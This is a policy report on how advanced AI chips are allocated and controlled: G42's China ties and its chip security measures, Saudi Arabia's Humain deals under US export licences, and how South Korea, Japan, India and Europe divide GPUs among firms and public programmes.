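Much of the resistance in Washington to supplying G42 comes from its past work with Chinese companies. It used Huawei equipment, and a notable part of its Chinese business was in AI research, according to Fortune (2023). The most serious allegation, published in the Financial Times in October 2025 and summarised by the Washington think tank FDD (2025), is that technology went from the Emirates through G42 to Huawei and then to the Chinese military, which used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD describes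 G42's role as unconfirmed. The allegation concerns missile technology and does not show that G42 passed on AI chips. If it is true, however, G42 passed sensitive technology to Huawei that reached the Chinese military, and the chip controls are meant to prevent the same thing from happening with AI chips.

G42 has denied an earlier New York Times report on its ties to China. It told Bloomberg that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies, and Xiao said that its investments in China were "already divested" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*). Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites reports that another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, took over G42's China fund. Both accounts can be true if G42 gave up its Chinese investments but they stayed under Abu Dhabi ownership. CSIS's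 *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* finds the same pattern in national policy, where officials say they are "decoupling" from China in AI but want to keep their wider economic ties with it.

The Senate Democrats also object to the financial links between G42's leaders and the president's family. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration, and Xiao later joined its board. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, denied that these links had influenced the chip approvals. He told Congress that the United States wants to export AI chips in any case, and that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its ties to China. The Next Web notes that nobody has found improper conduct. Still, the links make it harder to treat the administration's confidence in G42 as independent evidence that the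 company is safe.

G42's security measures are easier to judge than its intentions:

- It removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. Microsoft took a seat on the board and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.
- It runs its American chips under a set of internal controls called the Regulated Technology Environment. The State Department described this as "already operational" in a statement reported in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).
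- In February 2026 it announced a further framework for controlling American chips in its data centres (The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026)). According to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, Helberg said it would use cryptographic tracking and verify end users, and that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" through which American officials could see whether anyone was misusing its clusters.

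The common operating picture was less advanced than Helberg's testimony suggested. According to the State Department's account of a meeting in late March, G42 and its American partners "are exploring" one. The Senate Democrats add that a company with an interest in buying chips should not design the standard by which Washington judges it. That is a fair criticism of a voluntary system, though it would matter less if American officials could inspect the sites and records themselves.

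The July rule weakened the legal basis for these measures. Leber and colleagues write that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to its earlier shipments, and that the Emirates appear to have made no new security commitments in return. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 has a reason to keep its controls running until April 2027, because it may need BIS to approve it again. If G42 becomes a US company and BIS lists it without an end date, the US government will need another way to make it keep those controls.

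## Saudi Arabia: chips for Humain and its American customers

Saudi Arabia announced its AI agreements with American companies in the same week of May 2025 as the Emirates, but it buys mainly through a single new company, Humain. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), owns Humain together with the state oil company Aramco, which holds 49 percent according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain builds data centres and rents out computing power, and it aims to handle 6 percent of the world's AI computing workload, according to Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre*. Six percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would be 900,000, about ten times what the United States had authorised for Humain.

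Because Saudi Arabia concentrates its chip purchases in Humain, the company can place larger orders and BIS has fewer security systems to check. But if problems with a licence, loan or building site delay Humain, most of the country's chip supply will be delayed too.

### Four chip designers

Humain's main supplier is Nvidia. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, with "several hundred thousand" GPUs. The first order was for one supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA & AMD Score AI Hub Deals in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

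AMD agreed that week to supply Humain with up to another 500 megawatts of chips. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain* puts AMD and Humain's joint investment at $10 billion. Humain also signed a memorandum with Qualcomm, which is better known for phone chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes the memorandum as non-binding. The fourth designer is Groq, an American start-up whose chips run models but do not train them. Groq had a cluster in the Saudi city of Dammam before Humain existed.

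Having a second large supplier helps Humain when Nvidia's chips are scarce or expensive, although its engineers then have to support AMD's software as well as Nvidia's. It does not help if Washington refuses a licence, because all four designers are American.

| Date | Supplier or partner | Chips or power | Period | Customer | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Groq | $1.5 billion of Saudi spending | Not published | Groq's cloud customers | First cluster installed |
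| May 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 500 MW, beginning with 18,000 GB300s | Five years | Humain | Some Blackwell chips delivered |
| May 2025 | AMD | Up to 500 MW | Five years | Humain | See August 2026 |
| May 2025 | Qualcomm | Not published | Not published | Humain | Non-binding memorandum |
| Nov 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 units, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Three years | Several | Announced; 35,000 GB300s authorised for Humain |
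| Nov 2025 | xAI, with Nvidia chips | More than 500 MW, beginning with about 18,000 GB300s | Not published | xAI | Framework agreement |
| Nov 2025 | Amazon, with Nvidia and Amazon chips | Up to 150,000 accelerators | Not published | Amazon's cloud customers | Announced |
| Aug 2026 | AMD and Cisco joint venture | One system now, up to 250 MW more from 2027, up to 1 GW in all | To 2030 | The venture's customers | First system installed, the rest announced |
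| Oct 2026 | Nebius | Up to 50 MW | From late 2027 | Nebius | Preliminary agreement |
| Oct 2026 | Nvidia | 14 MW, about 6,000 B300s | From late 2026 | Not published | Announced |
| Oct 2026 | Nvidia | 70 MW, about 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs | Mid-2027 | 50 MW for an unnamed American company, 20 MW for Humain Cloud | Announced, subject to final agreements |

The rows cannot simply be added together because some may overlap. The 18,000 GB300s in Humain's opening order may well be the same chips as the 18,000 in xAI's first cluster. The AMD venture's gigawatt probably includes the 500 megawatts of May 2025. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts of October 2026 count toward its earlier targets.

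The largest number, 600,000, is also the least certain. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* explains that the plan revised the one from May and added sites in the United States. Chips for those sites need no export licence, and the companies did not publish how many chips would go to each country. It is also unclear what they were counting. The announcement as carried by TechAfrica News' *HUMAIN and NVIDIA to Deploy 600,000 GPUs Across Saudi Arabia and Beyond* (2025) promises 600,000 of Nvidia's "latest AI infrastructure technologies", which could include processors or network cards, while Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure* and most other reports call them GPUs.

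Amazon's 150,000 accelerators for a site in Riyadh are hard to convert to H100-equivalents for a different reason. They would be a mix of Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's own Trainium chips. The total would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were Trainium2s and about 380,000 if all were GB300s.

### Planned, authorised and running

If all 600,000 units are GB300 GPUs, the Nvidia plan compares with the authorisation of November 2025 as follows:

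| | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, in both countries | 600,000 | 1.5 million | 1.27 GW |
| Authorised for Humain | 35,000 | 88,000 | 74 MW |

The authorisation covers about 6 percent of the plan, or 12 percent of the Saudi part if half the chips go to the United States. xAI's first 18,000 chips would use half of the authorisation. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, nevertheless gave thanks for "the full export control approvals" in a post reproduced in Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

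The October 2026 expansion probably needs a further licence too. The 6,000 B300s have a combined TPP of about 324 million, which would leave at most about 1.8 billion of Humain's 2.1 billion. The 21,000 Rubin GPUs would fit within that only if each had a TPP below about 85,000. This is unlikely, because a GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 and Rubin is Nvidia's next generation. The American customer could partly solve this by obtaining its own licence.

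Much less is known about the chips that are already running. Leber and colleagues write that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and that some government services were reportedly using them. A system with AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers by the end of August 2026, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Neither source gives the number of chips. The AMD chips are powerful enough to need a licence, so BIS must have allowed them, either within the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s or under an unannounced licence.

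### Buildings and money

Humain's construction is well behind its targets. Middle East AI News (2026) reported in September that the company was planning a 6-gigawatt network around a campus at Al Sa'ad in east Riyadh, and expected the first gigawatt there no later than 2027. In October Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt data centre on the campus, with an option to double it, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Leber and colleagues cite an estimate that a data centre of that size took about 22 months to connect in the Emirates before the war with Iran. At that pace, a building begun in early 2027 would open in late 2028.

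Humain and the Saudi company DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned capacity of 360 megawatts, opening in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. That figure presumably refers to an early part of the same campus.

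In November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to a total of $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). According to Nexithon Technologies, up to $293 million is for GPUs that would draw about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt. Twenty-five megawatts would run about 11,800 GB300s, which cost $450–580 million at the prices used earlier. The $293 million would therefore cover half to two-thirds of the cost of the chips.

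Nexithon Technologies sees the larger loan for the grid as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. That may be right, but a substation is also a safer purchase for a company with a limited licence, because it lasts for decades and a foreign government cannot block it by refusing a licence, as BIS can with a GPU.

### The US-Saudi partnership of November 2025

The foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, signed a Strategic AI Partnership during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Its published terms cover five subjects:

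- the supply of advanced semiconductors
- AI applications
- AI infrastructure
- national capabilities, meaning Saudi skills and institutions
- high-value investment between the two countries

Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia offers land, energy and a location between several markets, and the United States offers its technology companies. The resulting data centres are meant to serve "local, regional and global demand", so the two governments intended from the start for foreigners to use much of the computing. The White House said the memorandum would give the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting American technology, according to Capital Brief.

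The published terms do not specify the number of chips, the delivery dates or the share for American companies. Even the reported Emirati draft was more specific. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either side has broken the agreement.

Saudi investment in the United States is part of a $600 billion economic package announced in May 2025. SemiAnalysis lists $20 billion committed by DataVolt to American data centres and $14 billion over ten years from Oracle for projects in Saudi Arabia. No published source links these sums to a quantity of chips.

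### Licences after November 2026

Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, so under the November 2026 rule every buyer there, including American companies, needs a licence for advanced AI chips. By contrast, the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies can import them into the Emirates without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this arrangement an "entity-specific approval framework".

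The difference in licensing between the UAE and Saudi Arabia matters most to the American customers. Amazon could order 10,000 GB300s for Abu Dhabi today, but for Riyadh it would have to apply to BIS and wait, which is a reason to build in Abu Dhabi first. Advance approval under the 2024 data centre programme could shorten the wait for a Saudi site, if BIS still runs that programme.

Leber and colleagues expected Saudi Arabia to ask for the same treatment as the Emirates and doubted that Washington could keep favouring one over the other. The November rule contains no sign of a change. A Saudi list like the Emirati one would let Humain buy without a fixed maximum, so anyone planning to supply chips should check whether such a list exists before applying.

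### Other Saudi buyers

DataVolt is the most ambitious private buyer. It is trying to speed up construction of a $1 billion data centre at Neom, the development zone that includes Oxagon, so it can sell computing power abroad (Martin, 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). There is no public evidence yet that it has received advanced chips.

Amazon is opening a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, separately from its agreement with Humain. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) puts the investment at $5.3 billion and the opening in December 2026. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) also puts the opening in 2026. A cloud region consists mostly of ordinary servers, so the size of the investment is a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

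### A champion that rents to foreigners

Humain plans to rent a large part of its capacity to foreign companies. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October plan. xAI's data centre would be bigger than any of Humain's other named projects except the AMD venture and the campuses. Nebius, based in the Netherlands, is to take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon.

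**Revenue** is the clearest gain. Fifty megawatts would power about 23,600 GB300s. Renting all of them out full-time at the retail price of $5.00 an hour each would bring in about $1 billion a year, roughly what the chips cost. A large customer on a long contract would pay less than the retail price, and Humain would also have to pay for the building, electricity and staff.

How much Humain earns and risks depends on who owns the chips. According to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*, xAI "will deploy" the first 18,000 GB300s. If xAI also buys them, Humain supplies only the building and power and earns much less. It also risks less, because xAI is left with the old chips when faster ones arrive.

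*Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reported in September that Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions from outside investors, and that finding customers could be difficult. A signed contract with a large American company makes it easier for Humain to borrow. Renting computing capacity to foreign customers is therefore partly a way to pay for data centres that the Saudi state no longer wants to finance alone.

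**Skills** are a more modest gain. Engineers who keep 20,000 GPUs running learn to handle cooling, networks and broken hardware, which they can later use in a national project, but they do not learn how the customers renting the GPUs train their models. More than half of the AI specialists in Saudi Arabia studied in the country, compared with about 15 percent in the Emirates, according to a workforce estimate cited by Leber and colleagues, so more of them may stay.

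To exert **influence** as host, the kingdom could as a last resort cut off the site's electricity, but only once without frightening away every other tenant. The threat is also weak while the tenant has most of its computing power elsewhere, and 50 megawatts is little for a company that operates gigawatts. xAI also gains influence in the kingdom, since its agreement includes deploying its Grok models across the country. Some in the Gulf hoped that American data centres would tie the United States more closely to their defence, but Iran's attacks on data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates have made that hope look weak.

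The kingdom does not gain computing power for its own use from chips rented to American companies. Saudi universities, ministries and start-ups cannot use a chip during a five-year rental, and the chip is several generations old when the rental ends.

How much the kingdom loses by renting chips to American customers depends on what it wants to do. The 6,000 B300s planned for late 2026 amount to about 13,800 H100-equivalents, nine times SK Telecom's training cluster. If Humain keeps these chips, it has enough to train large Arabic models and run many public services. Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war, according to Leber and colleagues. For that purpose, the kingdom loses little by renting out the rest. It would lose a great deal if Humain wanted to compete with the leading American laboratories, because Humain would be renting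 its best chips to them.

A government in this position can protect itself with a contract that reserves a fixed share of each new generation of chips for domestic users, gives it the right to take back capacity at set dates, and requires the tenant to train local engineers. The 20 megawatts set aside for Humain Cloud may be a reservation of this kind, but Humain has not said how much of Humain Cloud will serve Saudi customers.

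## South Korea, Japan, India and Europe: dividing chips among firms and public programmes

For most buyers in South Korea, Japan, India and Europe, location alone does not trigger a US licence requirement. How much computing they get depends mainly on money, electricity and their place in the supplier's queue.

Buyers face a long wait for advanced AI chips. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent in its next financial year, and Jensen Huang said that demand was far higher than that, according to 권's *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져* (2026). A shortage of memory chips was holding back supply. Systems with Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, were by then running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) reported that South Korea had received its first Vera Rubin systems by late November.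 Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on European AI, argues that manufacturers already make chips at close to full capacity, so sending more to one region reduces the supply for others.

Governments can divide the chips they get in at least four ways. They can let large companies order their own, subsidise cloud companies, share out a public pool, or hold a competitive tender. South Korea combines several of these and has published the most detail.

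### South Korea: 260,000 chips for five recipients

On 31 October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that South Korea would add "over 260,000" of its GPUs. The shares do add up, but the wording differs from one recipient to the next:

| Recipient | GPUs | How Nvidia worded it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 | "Over 50,000" in the summary, "up to 50,000" in the main text |
| Samsung | 50,000 | Over 50,000 |
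| SK Group | 50,000 | A data centre that "can host" over 50,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | 50,000 Blackwell GPUs |
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 | Over 60,000, of several models |
| Total | 260,000 | Over 260,000 |

The total is more than seven times the limit the United States set for G42 in November 2025. If every GPU were a GB300, the plan would amount to 658,000 H100-equivalents and need about 550 megawatts. The real figure will be lower, because Naver's share includes the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller GPU suited to simulation and robotics. SK's phrase "can host" refers to a building's capacity, not a commitment to buy that many chips.

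Four-fifths of the chips, or 210,000 GPUs, are for private companies, which decide how to use them. Samsung plans to improve its chip factories, Hyundai to develop self-driving cars and robots, and Naver to rent out much of its computing power. A start-up can use these GPUs only if one of the companies takes it on as a customer.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025) noted that Nvidia did not disclose the financial terms. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, it became urgent to know how firm Nvidia's promises were. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reported that the science ministry met Nvidia the day after he resigned and said the whole plan still stood. The day after that meeting, Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals had been "a handshake with Jensen,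 not a written contract". Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. Even so, buyers whose supply priority depends on one person's verbal promise would be wise to get a written contract.

South Korea has two advantages over most countries in obtaining Nvidia's chips. Samsung and SK hynix make the high-speed memory that Nvidia needs, and Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, mostly for memory. Nvidia is also an investor in the country. Nam reports that it paid 1.34 trillion won (about $1 billion) for 4.13 percent of Naver on 6 November, as part of a joint data centre business. At the reported price of $53,000 each, that sum would buy about 19,000 B300s, nearly a third of Naver's chip allocation.

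Public statements do not show how many chips the four companies have received. In August, Hyundai was still building the infrastructure for its 50,000 chips. Nvidia has until 2030 to deliver the 260,000 it promised.

### How the Korean state bought its share

The government plans to buy 35,000 of its 50,000 chips directly and get the other 15,000 through a new National AI Computing Center. For the direct purchases, it pays cloud companies to buy, install and run the chips.

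In the first round, in 2025, the ministry spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs. For the second it had 2.08 trillion won. It reviewed the bidders' documents and inspected their sites before choosing three preferred suppliers, as 최 (2026), in *[단독] 2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*, reported in May. The final quantities come from 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*:

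| Supplier | Vera Rubin | B300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 1,008 | 3,112 | 4,120 |
| Samsung SDS | 1,008 | 2,016 | 3,024 |
| Elice | 0 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Total | 2,016 | 7,688 | 9,704 |

The budget per chip, which also covers servers, storage and operation, rose from about 115 million won to 214 million won, or from $86,000 to $160,000 at the exchange rate implied by the Naver deal. The ministry attributed the increase to the price of memory and storage, and argued that newer models still made the purchase efficient. Edaily's estimate gives that argument some support. It puts the 2026 purchase at about 19,000 B200-equivalents, or about 109 million won each, slightly less than the budget per chip in the first round.

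The cloud companies apparently keep about a quarter of the GPUs the state pays for. The two rounds total 22,704 GPUs, but the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the scheme, has only 16,832 to hand out for public use, according to 최 (2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*). The other 5,872 presumably stay with the companies as part of their payment. At one of the sites, NHN Cloud runs 7,656 B200s for both government projects and its own business.

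At that site, NHN Cloud rents four floors of a Seoul data centre with about 13 megawatts for computing equipment, and has already taken up most of that power. 한 (2026), in *[르포] 엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다…NHN클라우드 'AI 심장' 가보니*, explains that many older data centres cannot take such servers because their floors are too weak, their ceilings too low or their power supply too small. Adding power is slow because the operator has to secure a larger supply from the grid and then wait for transformers.

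**The National AI Computing Center** is further behind. Two calls for bidders in 2025 attracted none, and the government then dropped its demand for majority public ownership. A consortium led by Samsung SDS made the only bid in the next round. The consortium broke ground in August 2026 at Haenam, in the far south-west, and aims to finish in 2028 at a cost of about 2.5 trillion won. The planned 40 megawatts would power 15,000 GB300s at 2.7 kilowatts per chip.

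However, the 15,000 chips will include Korean-made ones, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. The centre therefore cannot contribute 15,000 Nvidia GPUs to the 260,000 unless the government buys the difference elsewhere.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in November 2026 that the state had secured about 21,000 B200-equivalents and expected the rest by early 2027. For the computing centre, that date can only refer to the part that Samsung SDS plans to provide from an existing data centre in 2027. Whether the direct purchases can be finished by then depends on the unit. The two rounds leave 12,296 of the 35,000 still to buy if each chip counts as one, but they come to roughly 32,000 in B200-equivalents, which is close to the target. The original plan counted GPUs, so the government could meet its target with fewer chips by counting equivalents instead.

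### Who gets the state's chips

NIPA divides its 16,832 GPUs among three tracks: Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models), national AI projects proposed by ministries, and applications from companies, universities and research institutes. Of these, 10,456 are already installed (8,160 B200s and 2,296 H200s). NIPA will hand out the remaining 6,376, including all the Vera Rubins, from 2027.

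Companies compete for chips on the foundation model track. In the second round, completed in August 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. Motif Technologies, a small company with strong benchmark results, was eliminated because its model scored lower on usefulness. Naver Cloud, one of the five original teams, was no longer competing by then.

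The ministry promised the three winners "around 1,000" GPUs for the second half of the year, worth 40 billion won per team at six months' rent (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*). The phrase could mean 1,000 each or 1,000 between them, but the price helps to settle it:

- 1,000 GPUs per team: 40 billion won ÷ 4.4 million GPU-hours = about $7 an hour
- 333 GPUs per team: 40 billion won ÷ 1.5 million GPU-hours = about $20 an hour

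A GB300 rents for about $5 an hour at retail, so 1,000 chips for each team is much more likely. The three teams would then have nearly 30 percent of the public-use chips already running.

The contest spreads chips more widely than the Nvidia deal did, since it includes LG and the start-up Upstage, neither of which has its own share of the deal's 260,000 chips. SK Telecom can benefit from both the contest and the deal, as a contest winner and as part of SK Group.

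### Chips that stand idle

Only 51.8 percent of the 10,104 GPUs the government had allotted to 215 projects were in use by September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites industry sources quoted by the Korean news agency Newsis. In November the vice minister, Ryu Jemyung, nevertheless said that 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 budget had arrived and were in use (CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026)). Both statements can be true if the ministry counts a chip as "in use" once a project has it. In October a ministry official said that practically all of the state's own GPUs had been allotted, but that a research team may not need its chips every day.

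A smaller scheme, in which the state rents GPUs from cloud companies, has a similar problem. In 2026, 350 of its 478 GPUs ran at less than half their capacity, a slightly larger share than the year before. The ministry replied that usage varies too much for one number to be meaningful, but did not explain how it calculated the number.

A shortage of skilled staff may be part of the reason South Korea's government-supported GPUs are underused. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,354 Korean AI companies rated the shortage of AI staff as a more serious difficulty (4.25 out of 5) than the shortage of computing (3.62). The survey predates the recent rush for chips, so the computing shortage may matter more to these companies now. But if staff are still the tighter limit, buying more GPUs will leave more of them idle. The ministry has asked for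 3.85 trillion won for AI computing in 2027, up from 2.08 trillion.

NIPA has responded with new rules that will give priority to applicants who already have training data and engineers. A user whose chips run at 20 percent of capacity or less for the first two months must submit a plan, and NIPA can take the chips back if usage stays low. This seems sensible but lenient, because a team that uses a quarter of its capacity can keep all its chips while other applicants wait.

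### Japan: subsidies for cloud companies

Japan leaves ownership of the chips with private cloud companies and pays part of their costs. The CNAS index finds that Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of publicly disclosed investment in sovereign AI, though these figures include planned as well as actual spending.

Japan's economy ministry, METI, treats cloud computing as a critical good under the country's economic security law, which allows it to subsidise suppliers. In April 2024 it promised five companies up to 72.5 billion yen in total, including up to 50.1 billion yen for Sakura Internet, a medium-sized hosting company in Osaka. A month later it promised SoftBank up to 42.1 billion yen.

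Sakura planned to spend about 100 billion yen on roughly 10,000 GPUs by the end of 2027, with METI paying half. The subsidy comes to about 5 million yen per GPU, or $32,000 at the exchange rate of the time. SoftBank announced in July 2025 that it had installed more than 10,000 GPUs, including over 4,000 Blackwells.

The cloud companies choose their customers, mostly by who will pay. METI supports model developers separately through its GENIAC programme, which selects projects and covers part of their computing costs. Developers can therefore receive public help without the state owning any chips. The cloud companies also have a reason to keep their chips in use, because they paid half the cost.

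The company also bears half the risk. Sakura cut its profit forecast in 2025 after winning fewer large GPU contracts than planned. For taxpayers, this is partly a strength of the method, since shareholders absorbed much of the loss. But a company in that position may postpone its next order, which would leave the country with fewer chips than the ministry hoped for.

### India: a subsidised pool

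The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, 44 percent of it for computing. The first target was a shared pool of 10,000 GPUs. By late 2025 the pool had grown to about 38,000 accelerators.

India's government invites data centre companies to offer computing time by the hour, rather than buying the chips itself, and asks them to match the lowest bid for each type of chip. In the first round, completed in January 2025, the average price was 115.85 rupees per GPU-hour. The government pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill, and has put the resulting price at about 65 rupees ($0.75). The pool includes accelerators from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, so converting the 38,000 chips to H100-equivalents would require a full list.

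Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply, and officials approve each project. The largest early award went to Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that the government chose in April 2025 to build an Indian language model. It was to receive 4,096 H100s for six months, nearly three times as many chips as in SK Telecom's training cluster. Others can use the same chips once the award ends.

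Another advantage of paying by the hour is that if nobody uses a chip in the Indian pool, the data centre company bears the loss and the government pays nothing, whereas South Korea has already paid for its idle GPUs.

The Indian programme's weakness was its slow start. The government budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the mission's first year, then lowered its estimate to 1.7 billion. The low price may also discourage companies from adding their newest chips to the pool when private customers will pay more.

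Private plans are much larger than the public pool. Yotta, a data centre company that also supplies the pool, had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips by January 2024. Reliance, the conglomerate controlled by Mukesh Ambani, agreed with Nvidia in October 2024 to build AI data centres with Blackwell chips and is planning a very large site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Europe 2031 lists three announced Indian projects of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. Three gigawatts would run 1.4 million GB300s, nearly forty times the number of accelerators in the public pool. These capacities are still only planned, whereas customers can already rent the pool's chips.

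### Europe: AI factories, gigafactories and private clouds

The European Union has two public programmes with similar names. One supports AI factories, which are centres built around public supercomputers. The EU and national governments pay for them together through a joint body called EuroHPC, which had selected 19 by October 2025. Spain's 1HealthAI project, for example, combines a planned supercomputer for health research with free support for companies. The largest machine in the programme, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation.

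Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time under three schemes. The first has the simplest procedure and covers requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, the second covers up to 50,000, and the third covers larger requests and involves a fuller review. Fifty thousand GPU-hours is enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about two days. This is useful for testing or adapting a model, but a company that wants to train a large one has to go through the fuller review or pay a private cloud provider.

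**AI gigafactories** are meant for that larger work. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed building four or five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and a fund of 20 billion euros. Five sites would hold around 500,000 chips, as many as the Emirates were reportedly to receive in a single year. With GB300s, each site would need 212 megawatts and $3.8–4.9 billion of chips. Split among five sites, the fund would provide 4 billion euros each, roughly enough for the chips alone. Private investors would have to pay for the buildings, other equipment and electricity.

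By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest from companies and governments, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. It had planned to open the formal tender at the end of 2025, but missed that date because EU governments did not adopt the necessary change in the law until January 2026. By then, almost a year had passed since the announcement, and Nvidia had begun selling a new generation of chips.

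Private projects have moved faster:

| Project | Chips | Owner or operator | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Up to 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | Deutsche Telekom, with Nvidia | Manufacturers and other companies |
| Mistral Compute, near Paris | 18,000 GB300s in the first phase | Mistral, the French AI developer | Mistral and its customers |
| Loughton, near London | 23,040 GB300s | Nscale | Microsoft |

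Deutsche Telekom opened its site in February 2026, eight months after announcing the project with Nvidia. It saved time by converting an existing data centre. Nscale planned to have the Loughton chips ready for Microsoft in early 2027, where they would fill 320 racks and need 49 megawatts.

The Loughton project is in Britain, but an American company will use its chips. The British government paid for a supercomputer for British researchers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs. Researchers apply for time on it, and the state decides who gets it. Loughton has over four times as many GPUs, each about two and a half times as fast.

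Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. Five gigafactories filled with GB300s would use about 1 gigawatt. If the forecast is roughly right, even a successful tender would give European governments a say over only a small part of the continent's computing. The forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, which may be too optimistic.

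### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Volume | Owner | Who chooses the users | Failure or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct award to conglomerates (Samsung, SK, Hyundai, Naver) | 210,000 GPUs announced, by 2030 | The companies | The companies | No public delivery count a year later |
| Subsidy to cloud companies (Japan) | SoftBank: over 10,000 installed by July 2025. Sakura: about 10,000 planned | The cloud companies | The cloud companies, mostly by price | Sakura won fewer large contracts than planned |
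| Shared public pool (India) | About 38,000 accelerators | Private data centre companies | Officials, project by project | First-year spending estimate cut by two-thirds |
| Competitive tender (EU gigafactories) | 400,000–500,000 chips proposed | The winning consortia | The consortia, within the tender's terms | Formal call missed its 2025 date |

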